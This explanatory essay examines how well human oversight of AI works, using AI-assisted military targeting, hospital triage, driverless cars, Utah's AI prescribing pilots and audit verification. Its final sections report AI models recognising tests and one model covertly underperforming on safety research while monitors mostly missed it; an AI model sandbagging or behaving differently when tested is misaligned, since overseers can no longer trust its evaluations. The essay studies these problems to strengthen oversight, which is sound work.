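Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted targeting, because the technology also shortens the time they have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was apparently the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, which makes the Pentagon's Maven targeting software, so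 the hearing could raise questions about how officers reviewed targets in Iran but was unlikely to answer them.

Officials have said publicly that AI made targeting much faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that people would always make the final decisions (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). In May, Stanley (2026) testified to Congress about the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, saying that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and shorten targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

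Neither statement gives how long a person spent on each target. A targeting timeline includes collecting data, matching weapons to targets and passing orders along, and software could speed up all of that while leaving the reviewer as much time as before. Just Security cites reports of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That average isn't a review time either, because many people may have worked in parallel on targets that others had prepared months earlier.

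The commission's record includes a 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. Israel's military disputed the account, and nobody has published logs that would settle the matter.

### The school in Minab

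A strike on 28 February 2026 hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one US missile struck the school. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment pointed to the United States, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren, while Iranian state media reported 182.

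The Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings. Lawmakers say an outside general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, Egypt Independent reports. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the findings would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest. Most accounts of the cause therefore rest on unnamed officials.

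*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises the fullest of these accounts, also from Bloomberg. Its headline overstates the evidence, which describes several failures. US databases still listed the site as military, although commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a playground and a football pitch. An analyst had reportedly noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main database. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. With Maven, staff built and checked target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some expected the software to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not flag the school.

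Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a feature to Maven that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies.

Other anonymous sources blame the people using the software. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three people who told CNN that the target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored the alerts for "expediency". Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that former officials and others had reached much the same conclusion. Lawfare compares the strike with mistaken US attacks in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people in 2015 and 10 in 2021, neither of which set off a comparable debate about AI.

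These accounts could all be true if the alerts were in one program and staff relied on another, but they call for different remedies. Engineers can add a warning if the software gave none. If it gave warnings that people were too rushed to act on, more warnings won't help, and commanders would have to slow down or assign more reviewers. The public evidence does not establish which happened, or whether AI selected the school at all.

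Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a July bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it became law. This requirement might not have worked at Minab, because the outdated database there was a non-AI source. A check would have had to use recent, separately collected information, such as a new satellite image.

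Investigators also need records of when the military used AI. A US military spokesperson told reporters that the military had "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had involved AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without that information, a military can't calculate a catch rate for AI-assisted strikes. The Pentagon's main autonomy policy does little to help. It does not cover software that only recommends targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

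CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is more favourable, arguing that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, partly because it brings many sources together and lets people validate the AI's labels. That is plausible, but the ability to validate labels is not evidence that people do it well under pressure. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that existing tests of military AI do not adequately assess over-reliance or how people work with the AI under stress.

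### Measuring the catch rate

The most direct way to test oversight is to plant errors and count how many the overseer catches. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners inspect. A hospital could occasionally show the nurse a false "routine" label for a patient a second clinician has already judged urgent. If the nurse accepts the label, the second clinician must step in immediately so the test never delays care. Invented patient records would be safer, but they would understate the catch rate because the nurse could not walk over and look at the patient.

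Planted errors have to be rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search images for a target and found that they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A classroom test with errors in ten of 20 cases would therefore overstate how well the nurse catches errors at work. The triage system makes about one deadly error a week in some 1,900 rankings. Planting five more a week would keep errors to about 0.3% of cases and give the hospital 50 results in ten weeks.

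Fifty results give only a rough estimate of how often nurses catch errors. If they catch 40 of the 50, the true rate is plausibly between 66% and 90%, well above the 38% needed to avoid doing harm. If they catch 20, the range is 26% to 55%, and the hospital still doesn't know whether the review saves lives. Nurses would have to catch at least 26 to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 38%. The hospital also has to count wrongful downgrades, because the 38% threshold assumes only 19 a year.

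Blind second readings measure performance on real errors. A second nurse ranks patients without seeing the system's answer or the first nurse's decision. Reading a random sample would mostly waste her effort, because there is, on average, only one deadly error per 2,000 arrivals. Starting with patients who were sent home and then returned within days or died, and those whose priority the first nurse raised, is more efficient. If the second nurse finds 25 errors and the first nurse had caught 15 of them, the first nurse's estimated catch rate is 60%. The true rate is probably lower, because both nurses are likely to overlook the same unusual patients.

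Override records are easy to collect but also easy to misread. A nurse who changes 1,000 rankings a year may have caught 40 of the 50 misses or none of them. Changes over time are more informative. If overrides fall from 2% of rankings to 0.2% within six months, but the software still makes as many errors on a fixed set of test cases, the nurses have probably stopped checking. Approval times can reveal the same thing, especially if they get shorter at night or late in a shift.

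Drills test whether overseers can still do the job when they are under pressure or missing equipment. The hospital could plant its errors on a busy Monday evening, then switch the system off without warning and time how long the staff take to sort the queue by hand. An air-defence unit could run a similar exercise with friendly aircraft among the simulated missiles and some of its communications equipment missing, as the Patriot crew's was in Kuwait. Drills should also time the stop control, because an operator who needs eight seconds to notice a problem and press the button cannot stop a weapon that fires after five.

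Overseers should know that such tests take place, but not when. Managers should use the results to fix staffing, screens and training before they blame individuals. Nurses who fear the planted cases may protect themselves by moving everyone up the queue, which would raise the measured catch rate and make the triage useless.

### Protecting the overseer's screen

All of these measurements assume that the overseer sees true information and that the system obeys her commands. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue that human oversight gives attackers a new target. They map how data pass between users, the AI, the overseer and the overseer's software, then check each transfer for threats using STRIDE, a standard checklist that covers false identities, altered data, deniable actions, leaks, blocked services and unauthorised powers.

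In the hospital, an attacker might alter what the nurse's screen displays, flood her with false alarms until she stops reading them, or block her overrides. The attacker could also bribe or threaten her. These attacks can leave the AI unchanged, so a red team that tests only the model would not find them.

The most useful protection is to keep the overseer's information separate from the system she is checking. The blood-pressure monitor should send its reading straight to her screen without passing through the triage software. The part of the system that carries out an override should confirm it, because a button can change colour even when the override has failed. If the connection to the overseer fails, the system should switch to a safe state that the designers chose in advance. A triage system could hand every new patient to a nurse. The choice is harder for a drone, because an enemy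 who knows that it stops attacking when it loses contact has a reason to jam it.

The hospital should keep the logs where neither the AI nor the overseer can edit them, and limit who can change the nurse's permissions. It should also give her a way to report pressure from a manager, since threatening her can defeat the safeguard as effectively as hacking her screen. The red team should test the screen, the alarms and the stop control too, using a copy of the system so that the tests can't hide a real patient's reading.

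## Deciding how much autonomy to leave

The hospital can let the triage system rank patients by itself, have a nurse approve every ranking, or go back to having nurses do the ranking alone. It can begin by estimating how many critical patients each arrangement would miss in a year. Suppose nurses alone would miss 80 of the 1,000 critical patients.

| Arrangement | Critical patients missed a year |
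|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 80 |
| System alone | 50 |
| System with review, 20% catch rate | 59 |
| System with review, 80% catch rate | 29 |

At a 20% catch rate, the hospital would miss nine fewer patients if it dropped the review. Managers may still conclude that the review works, because the hospital misses 21 fewer patients than it did with nurses alone.

### When people and machines do better together

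Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and found a similar pattern. Human–AI teams did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The teams fell short mainly on tasks where the AI outperformed people. A reviewer who is worse at a task than the AI has trouble telling which of its answers to reject.

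Those experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and AI has improved a lot since. In a study published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Peter Brodeur and colleagues later tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of real patients at a Boston emergency department. With only the information available at triage, o1 named the right diagnosis or something very close in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for two experienced doctors. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the nurse is now more likely to be the weaker partner on cases described in writing, though she can also see that a patient is grey and struggling to breathe.

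Combining answers may work better than having one party review the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 written cases, mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models make different errors. The hospital could have the nurse rank each patient without seeing the system's answer, then use the more urgent of the two rankings. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.08 = 4 critical patients a year. The real number would be higher, since some cases are hard for both the nurse and the system. This approach would also lengthen the urgent queue and save no nursing time.

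Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI read the screening mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm. The two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with the AI found 261, and the AI alone found 246. The AI worked alone only in the first reading, because radiologists then decided together which of the flagged women to call back.

In a German study of 463,094 women, published in 2025, radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so some of the difference may come from which women they used it for. If a radiologist marked a scan as normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again, and these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. This study and the randomised Swedish trial make a good case for combining radiologists and AI, but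 they measured cancers found, and it will take years to learn how many deaths the combination prevents.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars allow a comparison between a machine working alone and people working alone. On its safety page, Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, whoever was at fault, while average human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common.

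Waymo compares its cars with passenger cars in police-reported crashes in the same cities, excluding freeways, and adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The company did the analysis itself, but other researchers can check the crash reports it used, which it must file with the federal government. Human drivers fail to report many of their crashes. Waymo corrects for this in its figures for all injuries but not in those for serious injuries, so it may somewhat understate its advantage in serious crashes.

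*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study in which Waymo's cars, over 25.3 million miles, had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. This partly answers the objection that the average driver is too low a standard because the average includes drunk people and people in old cars. The advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown. An early comparison, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles.

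The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would die in 271 million miles of human driving, too few to measure a difference with any precision. Waymo also changed its software many times while its cars covered that distance. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

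A good average can also hide a specific fault. US regulators have opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles after Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The company fixed the software in November 2025, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but a software fault can affect the whole fleet rather than one car.

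Even so, the case for letting these cars drive themselves on these streets is strong. A rule that put average human drivers back in control would probably have caused dozens more serious crashes.

### Arguments for requiring approval

The table of missed patients leaves out rare disasters. Suppose that once every ten years a bad update makes the triage system miss half of all critical patients for a month. That would add about 38 misses, or nearly four a year on average. A nurse who noticed on the first day would prevent nearly all of them, and she could notice by watching how many patients the system marks as urgent each day, without approving every ranking. In ordinary work, a reviewer with a 40% catch rate saves only one patient a year.

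People can sometimes handle situations that no designer foresaw. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. But people also misread strange situations. In July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported it descending towards them. Human judgement adds most when the person has time and a separate source of information, such as the ground radars that showed no missiles in Petrov's case.

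The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws a narrower conclusion from the same worry about surprises. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and on those that target people. It would limit other autonomous weapons by target, area and duration, and require human supervision but not human approval of every shot.

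Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, shares Human Rights Watch's concern about who would answer for an unlawful killing, since the commander may not have foreseen it and the programmer did not choose the target. The United States has replied in Geneva that the law of war already holds commanders responsible for how they use any weapon. That works well when a commander sends out a weapon known to be unreliable, but badly when the weapon does something nobody expected. An approval rule would help only if the approver had a real chance to recognize that an attack would be wrong, because otherwise it would only provide someone to punish.

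Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they cannot grasp what a human life is worth. This dignity argument does not depend on how often machines err. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has replied that soldiers kill civilians out of fear and anger, which robots don't feel, so robots might one day treat civilians better. Existing weapons also pose a difficulty for Heyns's view, since an artillery crew shelling a map coordinate does not consider the individual people there either. Anyone who accepts the dignity argument has to accept that more people might die as a result. The argument applies much less to triage, where the software is not deciding to kill anyone.

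Finally, machines might escalate a conflict before anyone can stop them. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares this danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down about 9% within minutes. No outside authority can suspend a clash between two fleets the way an exchange can suspend trading. In a wargame RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Military planners can reply that slow approval is dangerous too, because a side that expects to lose its forces while waiting for permission has a reason to strike first. One answer to both concerns is to let machines intercept incoming weapons but require a person to order any counterattack.

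### Arguments against it

Missile defence is the clearest case against requiring a person to approve every shot. A ship that first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying just above the waves at the speed of sound, has about 74 seconds before it arrives. An officer who needs ten seconds per decision could approve shots at one or two missiles in that time, but approving shots at six would take a minute and leave little time to fire. A missile travelling at three times that speed would arrive in about 25 seconds.

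Most critics of autonomous weapons accept this. The ICRC's limits and Senator Gillibrand's bill would both allow a gun that fires at missiles near a ship for a few minutes. But the critics argue that the exception should stay small. A ship's gun fires at fast metal objects in a small area, which is little evidence of whether a drone can identify a fighter in a village. The Patriot shootings show that even defence against missiles can kill the wrong people.

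Jamming is a harder problem because it affects ordinary attacks. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that drones able to navigate by themselves reached their targets 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for manually piloted drones. An army that required approval at the last moment would give up much of that advantage.

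A drone can overcome jamming without choosing its own target. Under Senator Schiff's bill, it could still finish an attack on a target its pilot had already selected. The army would lose the chance to attack anything else with a jammed drone. That loss seems acceptable where civilians are present but serious on an empty stretch of front line.

The broadest argument against requiring human approval is that it leads to avoidable deaths whenever the machine is better than the person. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more precise. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that there is nothing moral about choosing a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank over a weapon that can. Waymo's results support the general idea that machines can outperform people at a dangerous task.

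Anthropic's chief executive replied most directly, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to operate weapons without a person. No army appears to have published an equivalent of Waymo's data, such as how many civilians it kills per strike with and without human approval. Enemies also adapt to weapons in a way that other drivers do not adapt to Waymo's cars.

For medicine and driving, the decision should therefore depend mostly on the expected number of deaths, as long as someone watches for sudden changes. Nobody can yet credibly estimate that number for weapons that target people, which is a good reason to have a person choose the targets, even for those who reject the dignity argument.

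### The legal critique

Legislators who require human oversight still have to define the person's role. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that an algorithm lacks common sense and adds a human who has it, expecting to get the strengths of both. But the combined system has new problems, such as a bored reviewer or a confusing screen. Crootof and colleagues take no position on which decisions machines should make, but they argue that regulators should state the person's role and then regulate the whole system, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

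Their list of roles goes well beyond correcting errors. Applied to the triage nurse, several of them would need quite different rules.

| Why the nurse is there | What she needs | Would approving every ranking help? |
|---|---|---|
| To correct errors | Time and independent information | Yes, if she catches enough of them |
| To keep the department running if the system fails | Regular practice without it | Very little |
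| To treat patients with respect | Time to talk to them | Only if she meets them |
| To take responsibility | Real power to refuse | Only if she can judge each case |
| To slow decisions down | Authority to pause the system | Yes, but slow triage can kill |

A law that requires only "human oversight" lets the hospital choose whichever role is cheapest to fill. If the law specified the role, an inspector would know what to check, though the nurse would not perform it any better.

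Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* makes a stronger objection. After reviewing 41 policies, he argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies then do harm because officials can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to adopt the algorithm.

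The hospital could meet much of this requirement by testing its nurses on planted errors in a simulated shift and publishing their catch rate. But if the nurses fail the test and the rule keeps the system switched off, the hospital goes back to nurses alone and misses 80 patients a year instead of 50. Requiring proof that oversight works makes sense when the hospital relies on that oversight, but not when the system would save lives without it. The hospital should instead have to show that the arrangement it plans to use, including any weak reviewer, does better than its current practice.

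Armies would find Green's requirement harder to meet, because no exercise can fully reproduce a war. They could still measure how often operators under time pressure reject wrong targets planted as a test. If operators reject few of them in an exercise, the army has little reason to expect them to do better in combat.

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls the human operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After an accident, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. A case from Arizona fits her description well. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had disabled the car's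 factory-fitted emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the backup driver, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The driver did neglect her job. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that almost always works, and it had removed a safeguard that might have helped.

Making developers liable would move the cost to the company best placed to fix the software. The European Union has moved toward this with a revised product liability directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, but they must still show that the product was defective.

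How well this works depends on what counts as a defect. If the triage system's developer had to pay $1 million for every missed patient, it would owe $50 million a year even though its product misses 30 fewer patients than nurses do. The developer might stop selling the system or set it to mark nearly everyone as urgent. If the developer paid only when the system did worse than a competent nurse would have, it would have a reason to fix the worst faults and could still afford to sell the system. Courts would then have to decide what a competent nurse would have done in each case, as they already do in malpractice suits.

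Liability would do little to make weapons safer. US courts often protect military contractors that built what the government ordered, and people abroad who lose relatives in an American strike can rarely sue anyone. For weapons, testing before use and public investigations afterwards matter more than liability.

### Utah's staged pilot

A regulator can reduce supervision of an AI in steps rather than fix its level of autonomy permanently. One example, though not a life-or-death one, is the one-year pilot Utah began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes creams and gels for acne.

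The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three stages of oversight. In the first, two doctors must independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the cases weekly. In the third, doctors audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every reported side effect. Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026) reports that the first stage covers 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks, and the second covers up to 500 and lasts at least eight. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different review schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

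To move up a stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time, cause no serious harm and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to refer the patient to a human. The state must also approve the move in writing. If something goes badly wrong, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and doctors go back to approving every prescription.

Suppose all the patients come through without serious harm. By the rule of three, the results would support these conclusions.

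| | 100 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Highest harm rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) | 3% | 0.6% |
| Chance of a clean result if the AI harms 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| Chance of a clean result if the AI harms 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |

A trial of one hundred cases could thus reveal a bad system, but finding no harm would not be enough to show that the system is safe. Five hundred clean cases would be good evidence against a harm rate of 1% but weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%. That may be enough for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly mild. The table also assumes that the doctors would hear about any harm. In the first stage, they would stop some dangerous prescriptions before patients received them, so their corrections matter more than patients' outcomes for judging the system.

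It is less certain that the hard stops work. If only 10 of the 500 patients have a condition that should stop the AI, and it stops for all 10, it could still miss almost 26% of such patients. The company or an outside tester could learn much more by testing the AI on a few hundred invented patients with these conditions.

Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. Since January, an AI from the company Doctronic has processed refills of existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The figure rose to 97% when the company also counted cases in which a second doctor approved after the first had asked for more information. Only the higher figure would pass a 95% test like Nolla's, so the regulator has to define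 agreement before the results arrive. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

Utah has since made one of Doctronic's rules stricter. The company could originally move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, most of which might have been for a few common drugs. Now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately. The same reasoning would matter in triage, where few arrivals are critical. If the hospital copied Nolla's numbers, it would reach 500 arrivals in less than two days, and only about five of those patients would be critical. The present system, which misses one in 20 critical patients, would have a 77% chance of ranking all five correctly. If the hospital instead required 100 critical patients, the chance of ranking them all correctly would fall to 0.6%.

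The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a good answer for the first stage, but it barely addressed later ones. The state and the board have since formed a working group. Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) reports that Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't necessarily oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards comparable to those for doctors. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law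 and health policy, sees meaningful safeguards in the refill pilot.

The pilot also puts a doctor in the position that Elish described. Every prescription is issued under a supervising doctor's licence, even in the third stage, when doctors may have read only one in ten. Utah reduces the unfairness to that doctor by requiring the company to carry malpractice insurance or insure itself, and by forbidding it to disclaim liability broadly. Making the company responsible for prescriptions that no doctor has seen would be clearer.

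Utah says it is less willing to test an AI when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. It has kept emergency care out of its pilots so far, so the triage system would not qualify. But its pilots already go beyond acne to include an AI from Legion Health that renews some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce says this AI must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts. Missing that hard stop could be fatal, so a few hundred cases without an error would be much less reassuring than they would be for acne.

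### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that requires the Pentagon to consult Congress about new powers by the end of December, choose a commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. Each of the armed services will also set up its own part of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

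The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment for less than it costs the enemy to replace it. None of the milestones Vincent lists depends on a test result or a safety record.

The contrast with Utah is partly unfair. The memo creates an organisation, which can reasonably have an opening date, and most autonomous weapons would still need senior review under Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon also has a stronger argument for speed, since an enemy may field similar weapons first, while people with acne can wait a few months. But if Congress and the Pentagon judge the command by how many drones it fields, it will have little reason to delay a drone for another round of tests.

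The command could use stages and still meet its deadline. A new drone could begin by suggesting targets in exercises while operators choose. It could then attack only vehicles that an operator has selected, and search for vehicles by itself only after a set number of trials against a red team that can change its tactics. A wrongful strike would return every drone of that type to the previous stage. Commanders would resist this rule most, because it could take away a weapon in the middle of a campaign. The rule would also require them to learn of the strike within days, far faster than the Pentagon has investigated the Minab strike.

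## Verifying that the requirements were met

An inspector at the hypothetical hospital will probably receive a folder containing a red-team report, a certificate, a training register and the nurse's job description. Every page could be accurate even if the hospital runs a newer version of the software than the one tested and leaves the nurse's screen unattended after 6 p.m. The inspector has to check four claims separately, because good evidence for one provides little support for the others.

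| Claim | Evidence to demand | How someone could fake it | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider ran the test | Every attack, reply and score, with times | Run the test many times and hand over the best result | An outside team reruns a random sample |
| The test was demanding enough | The harms covered, the attacker's access and number of tries | Use a weak attacker, or train the system on known attacks | Run the same attacks on copies with planted faults |
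| The hospital uses the version that passed | A digital fingerprint from the day of the test and another from the hospital | Send the old fingerprint from a server running a new version | Compute the fingerprint on site, or replay stored cases |
| The nurse's control works as described | Approval and override logs, rosters, drill results | Warn staff before the visit | Arrive unannounced and run a drill |

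### Whether the test took place

An attack success rate in a summary is weak evidence that anyone ran the attacks. The provider should hand over the full record of the attacks, including the settings needed to repeat each run. An outside team can then rerun 100 attacks chosen at random. If the provider's reported success rate of 1% is correct, eight or more of the 100 would succeed in only about one in 100,000 such reruns.

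Genuine records can still mislead if the provider leaves some out. Under the pass mark suggested earlier for the triage system, a system that misses 0.1% of critical patients has a 5% chance of passing. A provider that tested it on 20 separate samples of patients would have a 64% chance of passing at least once, and could then submit an accurate record of that test alone. To prevent this, the provider should register each test with the regulator before it starts. Medical journals have required clinical trials to be registered in this way since 2005. It also helps if the independent tester holds the patient records, so that the provider can't practise on them.

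### Whether the test was demanding enough

Engineers usually verify software by checking it against a specification. Kroll and Berzins point out that this is difficult with a trained model, whose specification is only implicit in its data. The inspector therefore needs the failure criteria that emergency staff wrote before the test, and evidence that the attacks could have found a failure.

Engineers can test how well the provider's attack software finds faults by planting some. For example, they could make 20 copies of the triage system, each with one deliberate fault, such as ignoring low blood pressure in patients over 80, and run the software on all of them. If it finds only 12 of the 20, a clean result on the real system is much less reassuring. The method works only for the kinds of fault that engineers think to plant.

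How much an outside team can find also depends on the access the provider gives it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it would add for the triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | The auditor can send patients and letters and count wrong rankings |
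| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | The auditor can see how close a patient came to the wrong ranking |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain it | The auditor can calculate which words move the ranking most, and retrain a copy to look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | The auditor may learn that the data included few women with heart attacks, or that the provider already knew of a fault |

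Casper and colleagues argue that an audit based only on queries can mislead. Nobody can try every input, so the result depends on which ones the auditor chooses. The auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a filter that blocks the test letters may hide the fact that the model would fail on slightly different ones.

Providers worry that deeper access would expose their secrets. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the provider's computers without being able to copy the model. Auditors could also work in secure rooms under confidentiality agreements.

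*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because queries carry fewer risks than deeper access and give concrete evidence of how a system will behave. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and both apply to the triage system. An independent tester needs only queries and a good random sample to estimate how often the system misses ordinary critical patients. But the tester should have white-box access to find out whether a determined attacker could fool it, since a real attacker may have more time than the tester or may steal the model.

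Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most evaluators of leading AI models have the same access as ordinary users. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, so an inspector who reads "independently audited" should ask which level the audit reached.

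### When the system can recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Some AI models show related behaviour that nobody programmed. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), found that newer Claude models more often generated statements that they were in a test. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) described a model that did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and the company's monitors mostly missed it.

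If a system behaves differently in tests, passing them is not good evidence of how it will behave in use. The 2,995 correct rankings support a limit of one miss in 1,000 only if the system treats later patients the same way it treated the test patients. Adding more test patients would not help, because the system might recognise that they are part of a test too.

A hospital can run the triage system silently on live arrivals while nurses do the real ranking, so that nothing in the input marks a patient as part of a test. Engineers caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating in a similar way, by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. About 300 critical patients would arrive in 16 weeks. If the system missed only 0.1% of them, the chance of three or more misses in that period would be less than 1%, so three misses would be good reason to doubt an earlier passing result.

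OpenAI's result raises a different problem for automated red-teaming. If the attacking model or the judge performs poorly without anyone noticing, the tested system will look safer than it is. Copies of the system with planted faults can reveal this too, provided the attacking model can't distinguish them from the real one.

### Whether the hospital runs the version that passed

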